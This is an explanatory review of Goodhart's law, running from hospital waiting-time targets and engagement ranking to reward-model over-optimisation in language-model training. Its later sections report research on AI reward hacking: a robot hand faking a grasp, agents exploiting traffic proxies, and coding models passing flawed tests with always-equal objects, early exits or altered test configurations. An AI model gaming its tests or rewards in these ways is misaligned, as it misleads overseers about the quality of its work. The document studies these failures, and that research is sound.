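In the early 2000s the English government gave hospitals strict targets for waiting times, published their results as star ratings, and threatened the jobs of managers who failed. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes large improvements on the measured outcomes. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

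They also describe a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could deal with them within four hours of bringing them in. Some ambulance services altered their records to bring response times under the eight-minute target. The worst case they report is an eye hospital that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Twenty-five patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

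For those patients, the harm was as bad as the strong form of Goodhart's law suggests. To show that the policy did net harm, one would have to weigh their losses against the benefits to everyone treated sooner, and know how typical the eye hospital was. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) came closer to a fair test by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but not the same regime of targets. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The paper found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored work, or that patients left hospital in worse health.

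Under a reform in the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts with the public bodies that bought care. The buyers could see how long patients waited, but nobody published death rates. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to hospitals with few, before and after competition ended. They found that competition shortened waits but raised the death rate among patients admitted with heart attacks. They did not weigh the extra deaths against the shorter waits, so the study doesn't show whether competition did net harm overall.

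The two policies rewarded much the same thing, so the measure alone can't explain why one damaged care and the other apparently didn't. The 1990s hospitals were also competing on cost, while health spending rose quickly in the 2000s. This difference would fit the multitask model, since a hospital with spare money can treat people sooner without taking staff from the heart ward. Neither study tested this explanation, so it is only a guess.

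### Cash for scientific papers

Sohl-Dickstein's example from science is a cash bonus for each publication, which he expects to produce wrong or trivial results and fraud. In *Publish or impoverish*, Quan, Chen and Shu (2017) collected the reward policies of Chinese universities and found that such bonuses ranged from about $30 to $165,000 for a single paper.

There is less evidence on what such payments do. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) compared researchers' submissions to the journal *Science* from 30 countries between 2000 and 2009 with when those countries introduced different kinds of incentive. Cash bonuses were associated with many more submissions but no matching increase in accepted papers. Researchers seem to have responded by submitting work they would once have judged not good enough.

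If acceptance by *Science* is a rough guide to quality, this result shows that quality stalled. The extra submissions also took up editors' and referees' time, but that is a small harm compared with the claimed decline in science itself. Because the comparison is between whole countries, other changes in research policy may account for part of the result. The comparison also misses the fraud and trivial work that Sohl-Dickstein has in mind, most of which would go to less selective journals.

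### A recommender that shapes its users

Software can cause a similar change in people who aren't trying to game anything. A system that recommends videos or posts learns from what its users choose, and those choices depend partly on what it has already shown them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang built their simulated recommender to show how badly this can go. Each piece of content is just a number, x, and the user starts with a preferred number, θ = 0.2. The user's taste then drifts towards whatever the system has shown. After t recommendations it is

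θₜ = (kθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (k + t),

where a larger k means a taste that is harder to shift. At each step the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the system moves that way by an amount that shrinks over time. The only thing that differs between versions of the system is the initial size of these moves. The score for each version is the user's total satisfaction over 100 recommendations, with each one contributing

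1 / (0.00001 + (θₜ − xₜ)²).

The value of k is 5 in the goal, but the designers have overestimated it at 50 in the proxy. They therefore think the user's original taste still makes up half of their current taste after 50 recommendations, when it makes up only 9%.

That one mistake is enough to produce the failure described earlier, in which selecting by a proxy with a correlation of 0.8 led to a version with a goal score of 986, when the best version scored 56,539. The selected version's proxy score was 61,099. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the best version's proxy score as 56,539, exactly the same as its goal score, which may be a misprint. If the figure is right, the selected version's proxy score was 8% higher than the best version's, and its goal score was 98% lower.

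The size of the collapse is probably due largely to the formula for satisfaction. A recommendation that matches the user's taste exactly is worth 100,000 points, one that misses by 0.01 about 9,100, and one that misses by 0.1 only 100. Even the best total over 100 rounds is less than a single perfect match is worth. The search therefore favours versions that happen to land extremely close to the simulated user's taste once or twice, and a slight error about that user is enough to make them miss. If points fell more gradually with distance, the same mistake about k might reduce satisfaction much less.

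The simulation shows that one wrong number in a feedback loop can be enough to cause trouble. It can't show how often real recommenders fail this way, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say that it isn't compelling evidence about practice. It also doesn't establish net harm, which would require comparing 986 with the average result of a version picked at random. Finally, it leaves out the worry most people have about recommenders, that they change what people want. Satisfaction depends on the user's current taste, so a system that changed people's tastes and then catered to them would score very well.

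### What engagement ranking does to real users

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies, likes and time spent. They can also show posts in the order people wrote them, which is an unusually good baseline because it involves no optimisation.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each participant with the posts the same person would have seen in time order, and asked the participant about both. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts attacking the other political side, which people said made them feel worse about their opponents. Participants did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked to those in time order.

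Users rated political posts ranked by engagement no better than unranked ones, and on some measures they rated them worse. This is close to net harm on one part of the goal. However, the study asked people about posts they had just read, and a bad reaction may not last.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm had been raising its proxy. The amount of abusive content they saw fell on Facebook, but the amount from untrustworthy sources rose on both platforms. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other side, did not change measurably.

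The experiment changed the feed for only a small share of users. If engagement ranking does harm by leading politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, switching it off for a few readers would not reveal that. Publishers would still be writing for the algorithm, much as the teachers in Chicago worked for the test. So the results are good evidence against a large, quick effect on individual readers, but they provide little evidence about how the people who supply the content respond.

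### Whether every goal-directed system is at risk

John and colleagues argue that all these cases are examples of one process, which they call proxy failure. Proxy failure requires a regulator with a goal, agents whom the regulator rewards or selects, and a proxy on which the rewards depend. The proxy comes under pressure to diverge from the goal when the rewards matter to the agents and there are ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well.

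The parties need not be human or intend anything. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and the newborns race to reach one. In one litter of opossums, 18 newborns competed for 13 teats. Speed is a rough sign of health, so the race favours healthy newborns, but it also favours any that grow strong forearms at the expense of the rest of their bodies. John and colleagues describe addiction similarly, with drugs directly triggering the dopamine signals that the brain normally uses to judge what is worth doing.

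They think regulators can rarely avoid proxies. Most goals are impossible to observe directly. A government that wants fewer rats, for example, can't count them all every week. Nobody can foresee every consequence of an action either, and choosing consistently among many options means ranking them on a single scale.

That example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid a bounty for every rat's tail. People soon began cutting off tails and letting the rats go, and some bred rats for the money. When the government ended the scheme, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged. If the account is accurate, the scheme did net harm, because one of the easiest ways to increase the proxy, the number of tails, was to breed more of the rats the government wanted to get rid of. The typists at Lincoln Electric, by contrast, wasted their employer's money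 but did no damage to its letters.

The general theory doesn't predict that outcome, and John and colleagues don't claim that it does. By "failure" they mean only that the proxy and the goal diverge, and they stress that something often limits the divergence. A company that rewards its staff for useless work eventually loses money and has to change its bonuses or close. When agents compete for rank, they may all inflate their scores without changing the order much, so the proxy stays informative. John and colleagues also suggest that more complex systems are more prone to failure, but describe this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

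The theory is hard to refute because a measure's failure can be attributed to the pressure on it, and its success to something that restrained the pressure. The English waiting-time targets fit the theory whether or not they damaged care. The theory is more useful as a list of things to check, such as what other ways there are to raise the proxy and who would go out of business if it stopped being informative.

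The journal published the article with twenty-odd commentaries, and several critics objected to the idea of a goal in nature. The biologist Peter Nonacs denied that the marsupial race is a failure. He argued that a newborn that uses its strong forearms to reach a teat has succeeded by its own standard, and that evolution need not benefit the species. Another critic, Tuomas Pernu, similarly argued that addiction is a success if judged by the goal of the dopamine system, but he thought it should be judged by the goal of the larger system, in this case the person.

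John and colleagues accept that one can always find some goal that a system is meeting, but they reject Pernu's rule because the larger system's goal isn't always the one that matters. A market is larger than any of its customers, and a company that profits by selling them something addictive is doing well by the market's standard. This problem hardly arises for a ministry or a school, since people can say what they wanted, but in biology, whether a proxy has failed depends on whose interests the observer chooses.

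Other critics described cases in which the proxy was poor from the start and nobody's efforts had made it worse, such as a university judging its service to the public by counting its staff's media appearances. In their reply, John and colleagues call this open proxy failure, and keep the term closed proxy failure for cases in which optimisation itself does the damage. Relying more heavily on a merely poor proxy may still bring some improvement, but once people have learned to game a measure, raising the stakes will tend to make things worse.

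## Measuring over-optimisation of learned reward models

A company training a chatbot wants answers that people would judge to be good, but it can't ask people about every answer. So it collects a limited number of judgements, usually by showing someone two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. It then trains a reward model to predict these judgements, and the reward model's score is the proxy. Finally, the company trains the chatbot to score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

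Over-optimisation of a learned reward model is easier to study closely than most cases of Goodhart's law, because a computer can easily score a million answers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers generated up to 2,048 summaries of a text, kept the one with the highest automatic score, and asked people how good it was. Choosing by ROUGE, an older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, gave much worse summaries than choosing by a learned reward model, and quality also fell much faster as researchers generated more summaries to choose from. The quality of answers is harder to measure than their score, because human judgements are expensive and finding exactly where quality peaks takes a great many of them.

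### A model in place of the human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a model to label the data instead. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher score was always marked as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels.

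The researchers then optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, they generated n answers with a language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to produce answers that scored higher. They could compute both the proxy and gold rewards for any answer, so they could track how the gold reward changed as the proxy reward rose. They set the average score of the original policy (the language model before optimisation) to zero, so an average gold reward below zero would mean that optimisation had made the answers worse overall.

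One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sample was a rambling answer about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. Out of 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90 compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but the tornado sentence had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, while averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve.

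### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, which expresses in units called nats how far the optimised policy's answers have moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n it follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the original policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers it picks. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

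ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n increases optimisation pressure slowly, since each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats once n is large.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold reward R then closely fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

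The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how much optimisation raises the gold reward, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's d and therefore four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold reward returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the peak's d and therefore about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

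Suppose best-of-n reaches its peak at n = 19, which is 2 nats. The formulas then give the following.

| KL divergence, as a multiple of the peak's | Number of draws (n) | Gold gain with best-of-n, as a share of its peak | Gold gain with reinforcement learning, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 150 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 0% | 61% |
| 5 | 60,000 | −53% | 44% |
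| 7.4 | 7 million | −195% | 0% |

The two methods peak at very different divergences, so the table compares each only with its own peak. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, partly because some of the movement affects neither reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had similarly found that human judges rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same proxy reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

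### A measured reversal and an extrapolated loss

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning formula near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

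"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes a reversal, in which the gold reward rises and later falls, but it doesn't claim that any run ended below its starting score. It does say that the β term leads to unbounded loss in the limit. This is a property of the formulas, both of which eventually go below zero whenever β is positive. The best-of-n formula can't hold indefinitely, because the method only chooses among answers that the original policy might have written anyway, so the average gold reward can't fall below that of the worst answer. By the earlier proof about independent errors, this average can fall below zero only if the proxy's errors depend on how good the answers are.

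*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which mainly tests a remedy, reports a similar rise and fall with openly available models and a gold reward model trained on human preferences. With best-of-n, the researchers couldn't draw enough answers to see the fall clearly, so they had to corrupt 25% of the proxy's training labels. Best-of-n with a modest n against a reasonably good reward model may therefore never reach the peak.

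### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With the policy's size fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and a smaller β. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and vary only β.

In the reinforcement-learning formula, a small change in β can move the peak a long way. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats and the gain rises to 1.79. Making the policy larger, by contrast, hardly moved the peak, and a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

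More comparisons also improved proxies of every size, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, all of them predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Above that number, larger proxies generally improved faster as data was added. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

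Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new judgements during training. Suppose a company divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The extra term, βd ln k, is the benefit of starting each stage with a proxy whose training data includes the policy's latest answers. This benefit has been calculated, not measured in an experiment, and the calculation must fail when k is large, because the formula does not hold over very short distances.

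### Whether α and β separate two kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues connect their two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. They interpret α as a measure of regressional Goodhart, which makes the goal rise more slowly than the proxy when errors are independent and normal. Since the proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, the difference between its slope and α indicates how much of the optimisation is going into noise.

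This kind of noise can't make the true reward fall, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation proceeds, the policy writes answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length even after it stops helping. A larger proxy would then have a smaller β because it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately.

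The experiment doesn't test this reading, though it is plausible. A heavy-tailed error unrelated to unfamiliar answers can also make the gold reward peak and then fall, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of noise could explain the fall. In the comments on their LessWrong post, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader doubted that Goodhart effects could separate so neatly. The researchers replied that part of the regressional effect does separate cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

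### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods still over-optimise, even though there is no separate proxy to exploit.

The best-known of these methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength b, the ideal policy for any reward r multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/b), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which equals b times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward agrees with people's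 comparisons, so the policy itself now contains the proxy.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 comparisons, three direct methods and seven penalty strengths. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the share of these comparisons that the models won rose and then fell. When the penalty was weak, models often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a method designed to enforce the KL limit better than DPO does.

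The reinforcement-learning formula from the earlier experiments fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula describes it.

They attribute this to the comparisons leaving the policy's behaviour mostly undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people have compared the first two twice, preferring each once. A policy that gives each of those two answers half the time fits the data perfectly. A policy that nearly always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged, fits just as well if it gives the other two equally often. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so many policies fit equally well, and some favour answers that no one has compared with anything.

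When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of moves, all three methods shifted much of the probability to sequences that weren't in the data. In the regression with more features than samples, by contrast, the fitting procedure happened to pick a mild solution from the many available. Over-optimisation persisted when the researchers corrected for the length of the summaries, so it isn't only a result of the models learning to write longer ones.

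### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy chooses among a large number of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone has compared c pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from one that ignores quality. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

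σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pc)}).

The first of the limit's two parts comes from the KL budget. A policy that ignores quality has an average gain of zero. To do better, a policy has to favour responses that the first policy would rarely choose, which uses up KL divergence. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

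The other part comes from the data. The c comparisons involve at most 2c responses, of which about 2pc are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the 2pc relevant responses. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of these exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 ln(2pc)) in expectation.

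A simple scheme comes close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2c) responses, which gives a complete ranking. For large budgets, its gain is at least about 70% of the limit. This holds even if the labels are noisy, because a response's share of wins reliably indicates its quality when it has enough opponents.

Suppose one response in a hundred is relevant to any given prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, the gain can be at most 2.9 standard deviations, and a budget above about 4.1 nats (best-of-165) doesn't raise that limit. With a hundred times as many comparisons (300,000), the limit rises by less than half, to 4.2 standard deviations, and a budget above about 8.7 nats (best-of-16,000) doesn't raise it further.

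The theorem explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. In the scheme that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward, given the comparisons. When the proxy's average score rises, the expected gold reward rises by the same amount, so a larger KL budget never lowers it. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allow, as trained neural networks presumably are.

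### Testing the limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, increasing the number of prompts but keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They then drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain for any n up to 8,192.

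For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln c) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain. A curve in ln c explained 99.0%, one in √c explained 80%, and a straight line in c explained 57%. The ranking was the same for the larger proxies. A second optimisation method, which reweights the 8,192 answers to imitate reinforcement learning, gave nearly identical results.

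These fits are strong evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that the relationship follows √(ln c). For the smallest proxy, √(ln c) and ln c did not differ significantly in fit. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, ln c fitted that proxy slightly better. The tests favoured √(ln c) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

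The experiment also tests only half of the formula. Because Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each dataset, the fits don't show whether the limiting factor switches between the KL budget and the data where the theory predicts. They also note that the gold rewards weren't normally distributed. A company that wanted to set its KL budget by this rule would still need to estimate p, which the theory uses as a simplified measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another.

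### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that how often a proxy agrees with the gold model on a fixed set of examples can be a misleading guide to its quality. Their proxies were language models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and named the better one. Some gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit readers' votes, supplied the labels.

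The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating. These policies also fell less from their peak by the end of training, by an average of 60 Elo points, compared with 130 for policies trained with the reasoning judges. (A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 64% of pairwise contests.) The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning may not be responsible. In another comparison, training with a judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that agreed 82.3% of the time.

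A fixed test set measures how well the judge scores ordinary stories, but training soon produces stories unlike those in the test set. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same problem with direct methods, where the accuracy of the implied reward had little or no relationship to summary quality among models of the same size. In the story experiments, larger judges did generally train better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Among the reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

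### Errors that the gold model shares

In nearly all these experiments, the gold reward that represents the goal is the output of a model. The experiments measure how much the proxy differs from the gold reward, but not how much the gold reward differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

When the search reached 30,000 answers to their riddle, the proxy gave the highest score to a sentence claiming that a pothole is a weakness that lets water into its cavity and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". By the experiment's standard, this was the best answer in the list, though few people would agree.

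The story experiments have a more worrying weakness. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. A reader who saw several would probably object, but the gold judge compares only two stories at a time. The proxies also learned from the gold judge's labels and belong to the same family of models, so they may share its preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage.

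People make mistakes when they judge answers, and a gold model trained on their judgements will learn those mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's judgements would have scored this as a success. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the new labels would contain the same mistake.

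Shared errors of this kind can make net harm look like the loss of only part of an earlier gain. Suppose the gold reward with best-of-n follows d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1. Suppose also that 0.3d of this reward comes from answers that only look better, both to people and to the gold model. The real gain is then d(0.7 − 0.25d), which peaks at about 2 nats. At 9 nats the gold reward is still 0.75 above its starting point, but the real outcome is 0.15 below where it started.

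## Whether more capable systems exploit their proxies more

In the reward-model experiments, a larger proxy reduced over-optimisation, but many researchers expect a larger optimiser to increase it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that the risks of reward hacking "scale directly with model capabilities".

The claim is that when two systems optimise the same proxy on the same task, the more capable one gets a higher proxy score but a worse result on the goal. If it does better on both, it is just better at the task. The claim compares the two systems with each other, so it can be true even if both achieve more of the goal than doing nothing would.

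Researchers can make a system more capable in at least four ways. They can enlarge the model, train it for longer, let it search through more candidate solutions, or give it more freedom of action, such as finer controls, better sensors or access to more files. These changes may affect outcomes differently. In the regression examples, longer training could do net harm to a model with 90 features but not to one with 200.

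A fair test changes one of these and keeps the task and the proxy the same. Comparing two companies' chatbots isn't a fair test, because the chatbots also differ in their training data, their training methods and how hard each company has worked to stop its chatbot from cheating. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate language models, does not infer any general effect of scale from differences in reward-hacking rates between models.

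Anecdotes are weaker evidence still. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, and they argue that modern models can "supercharge" the old failures. But people remember the surprises, and nobody counts the times a capable system worked as intended.

### Simulated agents that did worse as they grew

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early controlled test. In four simulations, they trained agents to direct traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin to a diabetic patient, and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these tasks. Some gave the right concerns the wrong weights, some measured a concern by the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road network. They then gave the agents' networks between a hundred and ten thousand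 times as many parameters, depending on the simulation.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of these, it fell abruptly at a particular network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

One of the abrupt falls involved a car joining a busy motorway from a slip road. The goal was to keep journeys short, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake, which can raise the average speed. For example, if 21 cars would all do 90 km/h after a merge, stopping one so that the other 20 can do 100 km/h raises the average to about 95 km/h, even though the stationary car never finishes its journey.

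The smaller networks' behaviour did not indicate that this would happen. Pan and colleagues tried three simple detectors that compared a suspect policy's actions with those of a trusted one, and each did at best slightly better than chance on at least one of five tasks. The proxies were not obviously bad either, since most had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even under the trained agents' own behaviour.

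Results for other kinds of capability were less consistent. Longer training on an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, but enlarging the network under a similar proxy caused no fall. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic simulation, and more infection testing lowered it slightly in the COVID simulation. The proxy score hardly changed in both cases, so these results support only half of the claim. The extra freedom seems to have led the agents to a different policy with about the same proxy score.

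The harm represented by the five falls depends on how the researchers defined the true reward. For the diabetic patient, the proxy was the risk to health and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the danger of low blood sugar but used more insulin, a trade-off many patients would consider an improvement. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse only on political cost, which the proxy left out.

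The three declines in the traffic experiments are the most convincing. They are reversals, because they are measured against smaller trained agents. Showing net harm would require a comparison with the same roads before any agent took control.

In one of the Atari tasks, greater ability helped. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.)

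### Two policies that peaked at the same point

In their experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, a reward model with 12 million parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, which suggests that the larger one did not find the proxy's faults sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which they treat as a measure of how far a policy has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same. Results were similar with a proxy of 3 billion parameters.

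The larger policy wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but still did better overall. It also moved less in KL divergence over the same number of training steps, so it wasn't optimising faster.

They tentatively explain this by comparing reinforcement learning from human feedback to Bayesian updating, in which the original policy is the prior and the reward shifts probability towards answers that score well. On this view, a larger policy starts with a more accurate model of how people write, but the reward acts on it in the same way as on a smaller one.

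Gao and colleagues stress that they tested only two policy sizes, which differ by a factor of five, whereas Pan and colleagues covered a factor of at least a hundred. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL divergence, which holds the optimisation pressure equal. Their result is evidence that a larger policy does no more damage per nat, but it does not show whether a more capable system would optimise the proxy further. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that the smooth curves might not hold once models could.

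### Larger language models and a fixed reward

Two studies from 2026 trained language models of several sizes against one faulty reward, and their results point in opposite directions.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models that read images and text. The models had to answer harmless questions about a picture and refuse risky ones. The reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal, so a model could score well by refusing nearly everything.

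Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing a flawed set of tests. A program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, by quitting before a test could fail, or by altering the test configuration. They called a program a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but less than 10% of a complete set that the model never trained on.

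| Model size (parameters) | Answers judged to be reward hacking (Yao and colleagues) | Programs that were hacks (Beigi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2 billion | 42.6% | 8% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | – |
| 7–8 billion | 19.1% | 48% |
| 14 billion | – | 65% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | – |

The most likely reason for the difference is that one exploit was harder than the other. Refusing a question takes no skill, so the smallest model could exploit the first reward as easily as the largest, and extra ability mainly helped models give proper answers. Fooling a test harness takes some knowledge of programming. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

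Yao and colleagues provide rare evidence of net harm, because they compared each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. A much larger model scored the answers from 0 to 10. Training lowered average quality less for the largest model (0.64 points) than for the smallest (0.98 points), but 54.9% of the largest model's answers still got worse. The judge belongs to the same family as the models it scored, so it may share some of their faults.

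Average quality rose at every model size when the reward checked answers against keywords from a reference answer. Choosing a better proxy therefore helped more than increasing model size from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

They also tried an extreme reward, which gave a large bonus for one exact refusal sentence and penalised every other response. The effect of size then depended on the training algorithm. Between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% under an algorithm called DAPO. Under another, RLOO, it stayed at 67–68% and the loss of quality grew with each increase in size. The task and the proxy were the same in both cases, so a single rule about size seems unlikely to cover them.

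In the programming study, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86 during training. Its pass rate on the complete tests rose to 0.49 after about 100 steps, then fell to 0.12. The comparison between model sizes is less informative about program quality, because a small model with a low hacking rate may have failed both sets of tests.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference between sizes to what the models learned about the tests. They showed each model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and by what mechanism. The smallest model gave clear answers to all three questions for 10% of the programs, the 7-billion-parameter model for 62%, and the largest for 78%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the abilities to answer the three questions appeared at around steps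 27, 47 and 103, well before sustained hacking began at step 164.

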